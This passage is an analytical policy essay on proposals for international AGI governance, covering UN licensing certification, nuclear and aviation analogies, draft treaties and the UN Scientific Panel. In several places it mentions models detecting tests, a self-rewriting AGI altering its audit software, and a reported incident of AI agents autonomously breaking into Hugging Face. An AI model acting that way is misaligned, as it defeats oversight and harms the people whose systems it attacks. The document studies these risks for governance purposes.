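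3. A UN agency certifies the country's licensing procedures.

The scheme covers only nonmilitary systems. One advantage for governments that host AI companies is that their own officials would handle the trade secrets. The study does not make clear whether the UN would certify each country's licensing procedure or, as some passages say, "a national license" itself. Reviewing procedures would take mainly lawyers and auditors, but reviewing each licence would take engineers with access to the models, which is much harder for states to accept.

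### The study behind the model

Glenn's team began the study in 2023. In the first phase, it gathered answers to 22 questions from 55 experts and thought leaders in the United States, China, Russia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The team interviewed some of them, received written answers from others, and collected the rest of the views from statements online. Participants could skip questions. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) includes views from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase.

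The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants rated about 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. They could return any time before the deadline to read other people's comments and revise their own answers. In a traditional Delphi survey, organisers instead question experts in several rounds and base each questionnaire on the answers to the previous one.

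The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* says that 335 people from 65 countries took part. According to the full report, 338 people signed in, but only 229 of them answered at least one question. Between 179 and 190 people rated each governance model.

For the regulations, the report gives the share of participants who awarded 9 or 10, the top marks:

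- 75%: an AGI cannot disable the off-switch that humans control, or otherwise prevent human intervention
- 70%: humans and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules
- 57%: a developer proves safety before the UN certifies a national licence
- 50%: certification includes proof of alignment with agreed international principles
- 47%: authorised third parties make unscheduled inspections
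- 40%: the UN agency has random access to an AGI's code
- 39%: countries have national procedures for licensing AGI
- 29%: embedded software audits every AGI continuously

Participants rated safe outcomes more highly than the institutions that would have to produce them. Most did not give top marks to national licensing, which is the basis of the model. Some of the support was also uncritical. Sixty per cent gave top marks to a rule that AGI should respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which, as one participant objected, are a fictional device that Asimov himself repeatedly mocked.

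The governance models received these ratings for effectiveness:

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 19% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
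| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

These ratings are a weak mandate for a UN agency. Eighty-five people rated the agency model high or very high, but 84 gave the same ratings to decentralised AGI, which is nearly the opposite.

The panel was also self-selected. The Millennium Project invited "all those studying or working on" the subject to take part in its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), and its national branches recruited participants. People who answer a survey about governing AGI are more likely than others to think it should be governed. Of the participants, 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who stated their gender were men. Glenn and two of his colleagues are listed as participants. Many of the questions also covered only what a UN agency should do, on the assumption that one would exist.

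The study is still useful as a collection of ideas and objections, and some of the objections are better than the proposals. One participant asked how a civilian agency could control AGI developed by armed forces. Another expected AGI to emerge from unregulated military research, in which case the licensing system would not cover it. The percentages are very weak evidence of what experts in general believe, and no evidence of what governments would accept.

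### Certifying countries

One participant wanted to copy civil aviation, in which each country licenses and inspects under its own rules and the UN coordinates them. This is the closest existing parallel to Glenn's model. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well states supervise their own aviation industries, but it does not certify individual airlines. In June 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand over the way its regulator certified airlines. Later that year the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new US routes. ICAO withdrew the flag in October 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its airlines under stricter checks. ICAO's auditors identified the problem, but much of the pressure to fix it came from countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to.

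*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their regulatory systems, rather than firms or AI projects. National regulators would oversee the companies. The approach also draws on the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. José Jaime Villalobos, a co-author of the paper, later joined the AGI expert panel.

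Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Governments usually find it hard to punish a rule-breaker together, because each is tempted to leave it to others. To counter this, the organisation could make enforcing the bans a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to do so would risk losing its own certificate.

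The Millennium Project's model has nothing as strong. The organization suggests that the UN agency could intercept chips and restrict electricity for "serious repeat offenders", but only 38% of participants gave this the highest rating, and one pointed out that it would require a large expansion of international policing powers.

The proposal from Trager and colleagues would work well against a small country that attracts developers with lax rules, but badly against the United States. In Thailand's case, the biggest market was helping to enforce the standard, whereas in AI the biggest market is also the leading producer and rejects global control. If Washington stayed out, certified countries would have to refuse goods made with American AI, including much of the software they use every day, and very few would do so. The proposal allows for starting with a smaller group of states, but a group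 without the United States would have little leverage over the developers that matter most.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a more modest model, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit satisfies the regulators of several countries. Certification takes three years and includes an audit every year. Regulators could do the same for AI without creating a UN agency if they agreed on what auditors should check.

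### What an honest certificate could cover

Agreeing on that is difficult. Aviation inspectors work from detailed standards and decades of accident investigations. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe a young research field more than what professional auditors do. Still, a UN certifier would have few ready-made standards or methods to adopt.

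A more basic problem with testing for alignment is that models can often tell when they are being tested. A good result therefore proves little, though a bad one still shows something the model can do. Several people in The Millennium Project's survey saw the difficulty, including one who wrote that it is "difficult to see what would constitute 'proof' of alignment". Another found "safety" too vague and proposed formal proofs that a system would not cross specific red lines, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. But a proof needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour. Engineers might be able to define self-copying, but it is hard to see how they would define dangerous advice, since a dangerous biology lesson can share most of its words with a harmless one.

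A certifier could check a company's security and safety practices with more confidence. Inspectors can test how well the company protects its models from theft. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its models. Inspectors can also watch a shutdown drill and confirm that outside testers had real access, that the company reports accidents, and that employees can raise concerns without being punished.

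They would also have to make sure that the certified model is the one in use. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns of "model substitution", in which a company gets approval for one model and runs another. It also notes that Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion in 2021 in connection with fraudulent certification. Boeing employees had misled the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Aviation has one of the most mature certification systems of any industry, but it failed when the regulator depended on the company for information, and an AI certifier would depend on companies even more.

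A certificate would also become outdated once a self-improving AGI rewrote its own code, because inspectors would have approved an earlier version. The Millennium Project recognised this early, and one of its 22 questions assumed that audits of AGI would have to be continuous. It proposed putting auditing software inside every AGI, but a system able to rewrite itself might also be able to alter that software.

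For now, the only defensible certificate would cover a developer's practices, such as whether it guards its models well, can shut them down, and lets outsiders test them. It could not certify that an AGI is "trustworthy", and such a UN label might do harm by making people less cautious. A certificate for a whole country would provide even less information about the model, since it would show only that a regulator has a sound procedure for judging companies.

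### A dangerous ability in an unreleased model

To see how these bodies would work together, suppose that in March 2028 a company discovers that one of its unreleased models can break into water utilities' control systems without human help. The company already uses the model for its own research. Its government has a reporting law and a licensing system that the UN has certified, and the UN runs an observatory.

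| Who | When they would learn of it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Immediately | Restrict the model, try to remove the ability, or carry on |
| The national authority | Within days, if the law covers newly discovered abilities | Order tests, forbid release, warn utilities |
| The observatory | When the company or its government decides to share the news | Warn member states |
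| The UN certifier | Probably at its next review of the country | Ask for changes, or withdraw the country's certificate |
| The UN Scientific Panel | After someone publishes the evidence | Explain the danger in a brief or yearly report |

If the reporting law covers only incidents, the company may have no duty to report, because nobody has attacked anything. An employee might still tell the authority, provided the law protects people who do.

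If the government does tell the observatory, the warning would be valuable, because other companies might be only months from the same ability, and other governments could check their own developers and protect their water systems. But a detailed warning to 193 governments would probably leak, and would show attackers where to look before engineers had repaired the software. The observatory would do better to give the details first to the utilities and their suppliers, and to tell governments only that models now have this kind of ability. The panel's two sentences do not provide for releasing information in stages.

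The certifier would help mainly before the emergency, by deciding what a national licence must cover. *Certified Safe* warns that a company might secretly copy a newly trained model for its own engineers to use. If the licence applied only to release, as it would if it were simply permission to sell a product, which is how many people think of licences, the company could keep using the model indefinitely without breaking a rule.

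## A framework convention and an international agency

The AGI expert panel also recommended a framework convention on AGI, which it said "is needed", but for a UN AGI agency it asked only for steps "to investigate the feasibility". Each idea gets one short paragraph in the panel's report. The Millennium Project was more cautious when it announced the report, and wrote of "consideration of" both.

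### The climate treaty's pattern

Governments tend to choose a framework convention when they agree that a problem exists but not on what each of them should do about it. The UN climate convention is the usual model. Governments negotiated it in about fifteen months and opened it for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its members share the aim of keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level, and they must report their emissions and meet regularly. The convention sets no binding limit on any country's emissions.

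Limits came later, in a protocol that each member could join or refuse. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it did not take effect until February 2005. By then, annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by nearly a third since Rio. If states signed an AGI convention in 2027 and moved at the same pace, its first binding limits would take effect around 2040.

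The treaties that protect the ozone layer went much faster. States signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985 and agreed on binding limits in Montreal in September 1987. Only a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification.

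Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few leading producers, but those producers have no substitute for AGI that would let them keep their profits. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule, which lets parties adjust existing controls without a new round of ratification, is the feature most worth copying, because a capability threshold in an AGI treaty could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

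The panel asked for "flexible protocols" without saying how members would adopt or change them. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, addresses the delay more directly. It would have states quickly adopt a convention on sharing benefits, reducing risks and making legitimate decisions, together with protocols on the most urgent problems, including one on public safety and security. This would avoid Kyoto's long gap, but states would have to settle the hardest questions at the start, losing the chance to postpone them that makes a framework convention attractive.

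### Risk tiers and joint laboratories

In the English text that dw2 reprints, the panel wanted the convention to define "clear risk tiers requiring proportionate international action". The listed actions range from common standards through licences to joint research facilities for "higher-risk AGI". The panel added "red lines or tripwires". A red line is something nobody may do, while a tripwire is a measurable event that triggers a response agreed in advance, such as an emergency meeting or a pause in training.

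The experts did not say which systems belong in which tier. As a hypothetical example, a model that does office work as well as a professional might only have to meet common standards. A model that can break into computer networks without help might need a licence, and one that can design its own successors might be allowed only in a shared facility. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A company would then already have a top-tier model by the time anyone knew it belonged in that tier. Governments use thresholds of computing power partly for this reason, despite their flaws.

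The joint facilities are the most ambitious part of the convention and the least explained. The panel did not say whether the facilities would build high-risk AGI or only study it, or whether companies would have to stop their own work. If companies could continue, the facilities would add to the competition to build AGI. If they had to stop, American companies would be handing their most valuable research to an institution shared with China.

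The United States proposed a similar arrangement in 1946. Its Baruch Plan, presented to the UN, would have given an international authority control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat this failure as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

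A shared laboratory for safety research would be easier to agree on, but cooperation on safety also has limits. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as described by Hatz, found that the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Belfield avoids the problem by proposing a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Such a project might work as an alliance, but it could not serve as the joint facility of a UN convention.

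### Red lines

At a UN meeting on 22 September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa announced a campaign for binding limits on AI. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed on to it. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they included ten Nobel laureates and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both members of the AGI expert panel, also supported the campaign. The signatories wanted governments to agree on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to permit, and to have enforcement in place, by the end of 2026.

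The deadline is less than four weeks away and governments have not concluded such an agreement. The deadline was never realistic, because it gave governments fifteen months, about as long as they took to negotiate the climate convention, which has no binding limits.

The signatories also did not say what the red lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points to an earlier 2024 statement that did. Its signatories, who included senior Chinese scientists, wanted to ban AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or hide their abilities during tests. Leaving out the list probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it gave diplomats no specific bans to negotiate.

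Banning a use of AI, such as designing a pathogen, is ordinary lawmaking because the ban applies to people. Banning a behaviour of the model itself is harder because a model cannot be a party to a treaty. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents carried out what looks very much like an autonomous cyberattack, but nobody at the company ordered one. A treaty would have to decide whether a developer breaks the rule whenever its model misbehaves, or only when the developer took too few precautions. The first option would give companies a stronger reason to be careful. The second would be fairer to a company that took every known precaution, but would leave room for dispute about how much precaution was enough.

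A more practical kind of red line has a precedent in genetics. In 1975 scientists agreed on limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. As the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recounts, they matched the required containment to the estimated risk, and effectively ruled out some high-risk experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid developers to train or run a dangerous system unless they showed that they could contain it. Inspectors could check the containment beforehand. They could check compliance with a ban on power-seeking only by testing the model, which might detect the test.

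### Draft treaties

Unlike the climate treaty, the published drafts put their strict limits in the main text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early example of such a limit, a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power.

The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence for a period that MIRI thinks could last decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles. Article I, modelled on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in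 their territory work towards it. Members need not enforce this ban against countries outside the agreement, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

The text of November 2025 bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about twenty times as many, so the ban would cover models that people have used for years. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that the treaty includes best-guess numbers to make it feel more concrete, although the NPT leaves such details to the IAEA. It also advises against smaller first steps that would keep open the option of a halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

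MIRI disagrees with the expert panel about this. A framework convention makes sense if states have years to build agreement. If they do not, as MIRI believes, a treaty that sets no limits may only reassure people. But a treaty that the United States and China would never sign would not stop anything either, and the MIRI authors concede that theirs "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". Their draft is most useful as a source of clauses that negotiators could adapt for a protocol, with less strict numerical limits.

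Glenn listed among the next steps a UN treaty that Villalobos is working on at the Future of Life Institute. It does not appear to be public yet. It could be the first draft from inside the group that asked for the convention, and whether it puts limits in the main text or in protocols will matter more than most of its wording.

### What the nuclear inspectorate does

Guterres suggested the IAEA as a model and said he would react favourably to a new UN agency on AI, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Sam Altman has also said that the world may need something like the IAEA. The comparison is easier to judge by looking at inspection, counting, funding and enforcement separately.

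IAEA inspectors visit reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material. They check seals and cameras, take samples and compare what they find with what the state has declared. The Advisory Body counts 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, among them the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. The same exemption would make an AI agency ineffective, because those two countries have the developers that most need inspecting. An AI agency would need, from the start, access that the great powers have never given the IAEA.

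Inspectors could find large data centres by their power use and trace many of the chips in them because few companies are involved in making them. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of one million people. He also reports that each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies.

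The Advisory Body reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its members wrote that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and that weaponised AI "promises to be neither". Both views can be right, because they concern different stages. Training a frontier model is expensive and takes place in a few enormous buildings, but the finished model is a file that a thief could carry out on a few hard drives. An inspectorate would therefore be most effective before and during training, and much less effective afterwards.

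### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The IAEA's accounts work much like those of a warehouse. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is actually there:

*missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

If a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should contain 90 kg. The agency watches for losses of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. It aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium within a month. This is difficult in a big plant, because if eight tonnes of plutonium pass through in a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

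Chips are easy to count by comparison. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique number for each advanced chip, records of who has owned it, and random audits. This part of the analogy works well, but a registry would show only who has the means to train a model, since the same ten thousand chips can train a dangerous system or serve ordinary customers.

Nobody can count the models themselves in this way. Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, but a stolen model is still on the company's servers, so a count would not reveal the theft. There is also no agreed equivalent of 8 kg, because nobody knows how much capability is enough for a catastrophe. Detecting a theft within a month would be far too slow, since a copy can be running in another country within hours.

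### Paying for inspectors and punishing breaches

The IAEA's member states fund its regular work through compulsory contributions, roughly in proportion to what they pay the UN. The regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to inspections. Voluntary contributions fund much of the technical help to poorer countries. An AI agency could easily be funded the same way, and the amount is tiny compared with what companies spend on data centres. Keeping good staff might be harder than finding the money, because the agency would compete for them with the companies it inspects.

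When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's head, who takes it to a board of member states. The board can suspend a country's benefits and must report the breach to the UN Security Council. North Korea's case shows the limits of this process. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times, so in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the case in April, and in May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. The Council imposed major sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

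In this case the accounting worked well but the enforcement did not. Enforcement would be weaker still against the leading AI countries, because the United States or China could veto any action against itself. The most likely substitute is restricting trade, as in the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without approved safeguards. It would also be weak against the United States, whose companies design the chips, and would become less effective against China as China learns to make its own.

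The IAEA also rests on a bargain in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency would need to offer something comparable. Companies already sell AI almost everywhere, so access to ordinary models would be a poor reward. Guaranteed access to chips, or to the best tools for defending against AI cyberattacks, might work better.

Hatz disagrees with critics who conclude from differences like these that the nuclear analogy is useless. She argues that a comparison can be valuable because it shows which policies will *not* transfer. Her review is particularly helpful on timing. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that limiting the spread of weapons served them both. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what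 stability would mean. If so, a treaty between the United States and China would have to come before a strong agency, and the UN could do little more than prepare for it.

### Why the Advisory Body held back

The Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider an international AI agency. Its members gave two main reasons in 2024 for not recommending one. Their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They had also limited themselves to what the UN could achieve within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the group, told reporters that the decision did not mean "that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News.

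The members named three developments that could justify starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024

As of December 2026, the first condition has arguably been met, because it requires only the prospect, which the Hugging Face break-in made hard to deny. The break-in did not meet the second, because investigators traced the agents to OpenAI. The third depends on a definition that the members did not give. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they are not better than people at everything.

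The Advisory Body's own test therefore supports reopening the question, as does its warning that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. Its members listed possible tasks for an agency, including setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents and checking that states keep their promises. They did not set a date for a review or make anyone responsible for deciding that a threshold had been reached. The obvious candidate for that role is the UN Scientific Panel, which they thought could commission research on the subject.

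### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the most prominent government appeal so far, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because two are Finnish and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the figure of 20 countries. Aguirre counted 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the Commission the day after the launch. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

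The leaders asked three groups to act:

- **Companies** should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give all regions access to expertise and trusted testing.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution.

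The institution would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last task resembles the tripwire the AGI expert panel wanted, but the leaders wrote about frontier AI and so avoided the dispute over what AGI is. They did not say where the thresholds should be or promise that the institution would be part of the UN.

The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only governments can require every company to test, and the signatories did not commit to passing such laws. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but wanted every country to start licensing AI systems at once and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

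Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands took a more practical step in Paris on 9 November, when they signed a declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the text from the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they commit to a common framework for testing frontier models, which would cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. An agency could not verify much without common tests, and this work would be useful even if no agency follows. But the declaration is voluntary, and Google did not sign it that day.

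### A feasibility study by willing states

The proposals vary in how much they settle.

| Body | Mandate | Membership | Powers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for comparison | Promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that states do not divert it to weapons | States that ratify its Statute | Inspect under agreements with states; report breaches to the Security Council | Compulsory shares and voluntary gifts |
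| AGI expert panel's convention | Manage AGI risks and share benefits | States that ratify it | Standards, licences, joint facilities, red lines or tripwires, by risk tier | Not specified |
| AGI expert panel's agency | Left to the feasibility study | Left to the feasibility study | Possibly like the IAEA's | Not specified |
| Advisory Body's possible agency | Set safety standards, monitor dangerous AI and promote peaceful uses | For UN member states to decide | Investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses | Not specified |
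| Institution in the September 2026 call | Set standards for frontier AI | For UN member states to explore | Enable verification; convene states at capability thresholds | Not specified |

Nobody has said who would pay for any of the new bodies, and the membership column doesn't show whether the United States and China would join. A feasibility study could at least give governments figures and options.

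Glenn's "Committee of the Willing" would do this under a UN resolution. He has reduced the committee's task. The Millennium Project's open letter of September 2024 proposed that a committee of the willing draft a UN convention, which could then lead to an agency. The smaller task is the better starting point, since a study does not require governments to accept limits or inspectors.

A study may not need a resolution. A group of governments can commission one and present it to the Assembly afterwards, which would avoid a vote that opponents could delay. The countries behind the September call are natural candidates because they have already asked UN members to explore an institution. They have not adopted Glenn's plan, but commissioning a study would be an easy way to follow up on that call.

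To be worthwhile, the study should include a trial inspection as well as a comparison of legal models. Belfield makes trial audits of data centres the last step in building his agency, but a small one could come much earlier. The United Arab Emirates signed the call and is building one of the world's largest AI data centres with American partners. If inspectors could count the chips there and confirm how much training was taking place without learning any company's secrets, governments would know that the central part of an AI inspectorate can work. If the companies or the US government refused to let inspectors in, governments would learn of that obstacle before spending years negotiating a treaty.

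## How the UN Scientific Panel on AI is built

The UN Scientific Panel has been working since March 2026, while the institutions that campaigners want for AGI are still proposals. Glenn and the Club of Rome want the panel to add a working group on AGI, and any future observatory or agency would probably rely on its evidence. How far governments can trust that evidence depends partly on the panel's rules, which diplomats negotiated for eight months in 2025.

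### From a recommendation to a mandate

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, committing to set up the scientific panel that the Advisory Body had proposed. They left the details to talks in New York, which the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected ideas from the first consultations, proposed a broader role for the panel than it eventually received. Its experts would have watched for new developments, issued early warnings about fast-moving technology, and started research on what poorer countries lack. The International Chamber of Commerce, speaking for business, wanted a narrower role and asked for a clear statement that the panel would do no new research (ICC, 2025).

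The final mandate covers only "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and does not include early warning, although the United Nations' *FAQ* calls the panel "an early-warning system". The panel's members can warn governments through a short brief, but only based on work others have done.

### What the resolution requires

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long. These are its main rules for the panel:

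- Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of 40 names, which the Assembly appoints.
- Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- They write one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they think it necessary.
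- The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.
- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.
- The UN Secretariat supports the panel "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

The yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, members can tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but cannot tell them to ban systems that rely on it. Some governments want more. At a briefing in June 2026, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

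"Within existing resources" means the Assembly gave the panel no new money. The Secretariat has to take staff from other work, and donors pay for much of the rest. At the same briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. One in Madrid in April had helped members agree on the shape of their first report.

The panel can study only non-military AI. The resolution's preamble sets this limit, which diplomats tightened during negotiations. By July 2025 it covered the panel's activities as well as the resolution itself. The digital-rights group Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The resolution does not explain how to treat a model that both an army and a hospital could use, which is a serious gap for AGI. An AGI project run by a defence ministry would clearly be excluded.

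### What governments bargained over

Successive drafts show long disputes among diplomats over how much say governments should have in choosing and guiding the experts, and over whether the Global Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text.

| Draft | Who would choose the experts | How governments would follow their work | What the Dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Through the Dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs |
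| 15 May | A committee of 20, half chosen by governments and half by the Secretary-General | A "Plenary on AI" that meets twice a year and gives input | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's closed list | One discussion a year in the Assembly | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| 24 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Up to two discussions a year | A separate Assembly resolution |
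| 17 July | The same, without a reference to governments' nominations | The same | A negotiated declaration |
| 26 August (adopted) | The same, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations | The same | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

In the March draft, the 20 experts would have run the panel and the 40 advisers would only have contributed. The May draft merged the two groups. It also added the Plenary on AI, a new body under the Assembly that would discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Plenary was the closest governments came to a formal channel for guiding the scientists.

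In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says his bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, later told the Assembly that developing countries know best what it is like to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

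The richer countries largely got what they wanted in the draft of 4 June, which the UN published as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. It had neither the plenary nor the appointment committee. It also only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the March draft had required them to.

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised this version for giving states too much control over appointments. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China, which wanted member states to lead AI governance, could not support that version. The two objections are compatible because the Assembly would have appointed the experts, but governments would have had no standing way to guide them afterwards.

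Three weeks later, the diplomats fixed some of the problems. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists the changes. Candidates would have to disclose conflicts of interest, the Assembly could discuss the panel's work twice a year instead of once, nobody employed by the UN could join, and no country could have more than two of its nationals among the experts.

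In a letter dated 17 July, the two lead ambassadors, from Costa Rica and Spain, called the fourth revision the "final draft" (Chan Valverde, 2025). They put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. The new draft limited members from the same organisation to two, but dropped the nationality limit and the reference to governments' nominations.

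At least one delegation presumably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. Both provisions are back in the text that the Assembly adopted. Developing countries had pressed for a bigger role in nominations, so this looks like one of the concessions that secured their agreement. In their statement at the adoption, Group of 77 (2025), they still warned others not to mistake flexibility for a willingness to give up core priorities, the first of which was helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

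Governments therefore have a say in who sits on the panel but almost none in what its members write. This is probably better than the reverse, because outsiders can see a nomination and argue about it, but they can't see when a scientist softens a sentence to please a ministry.

### Choosing 40 people from more than 2,600

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates to the panel on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote, over American objections. Their terms run until 11 February 2029.

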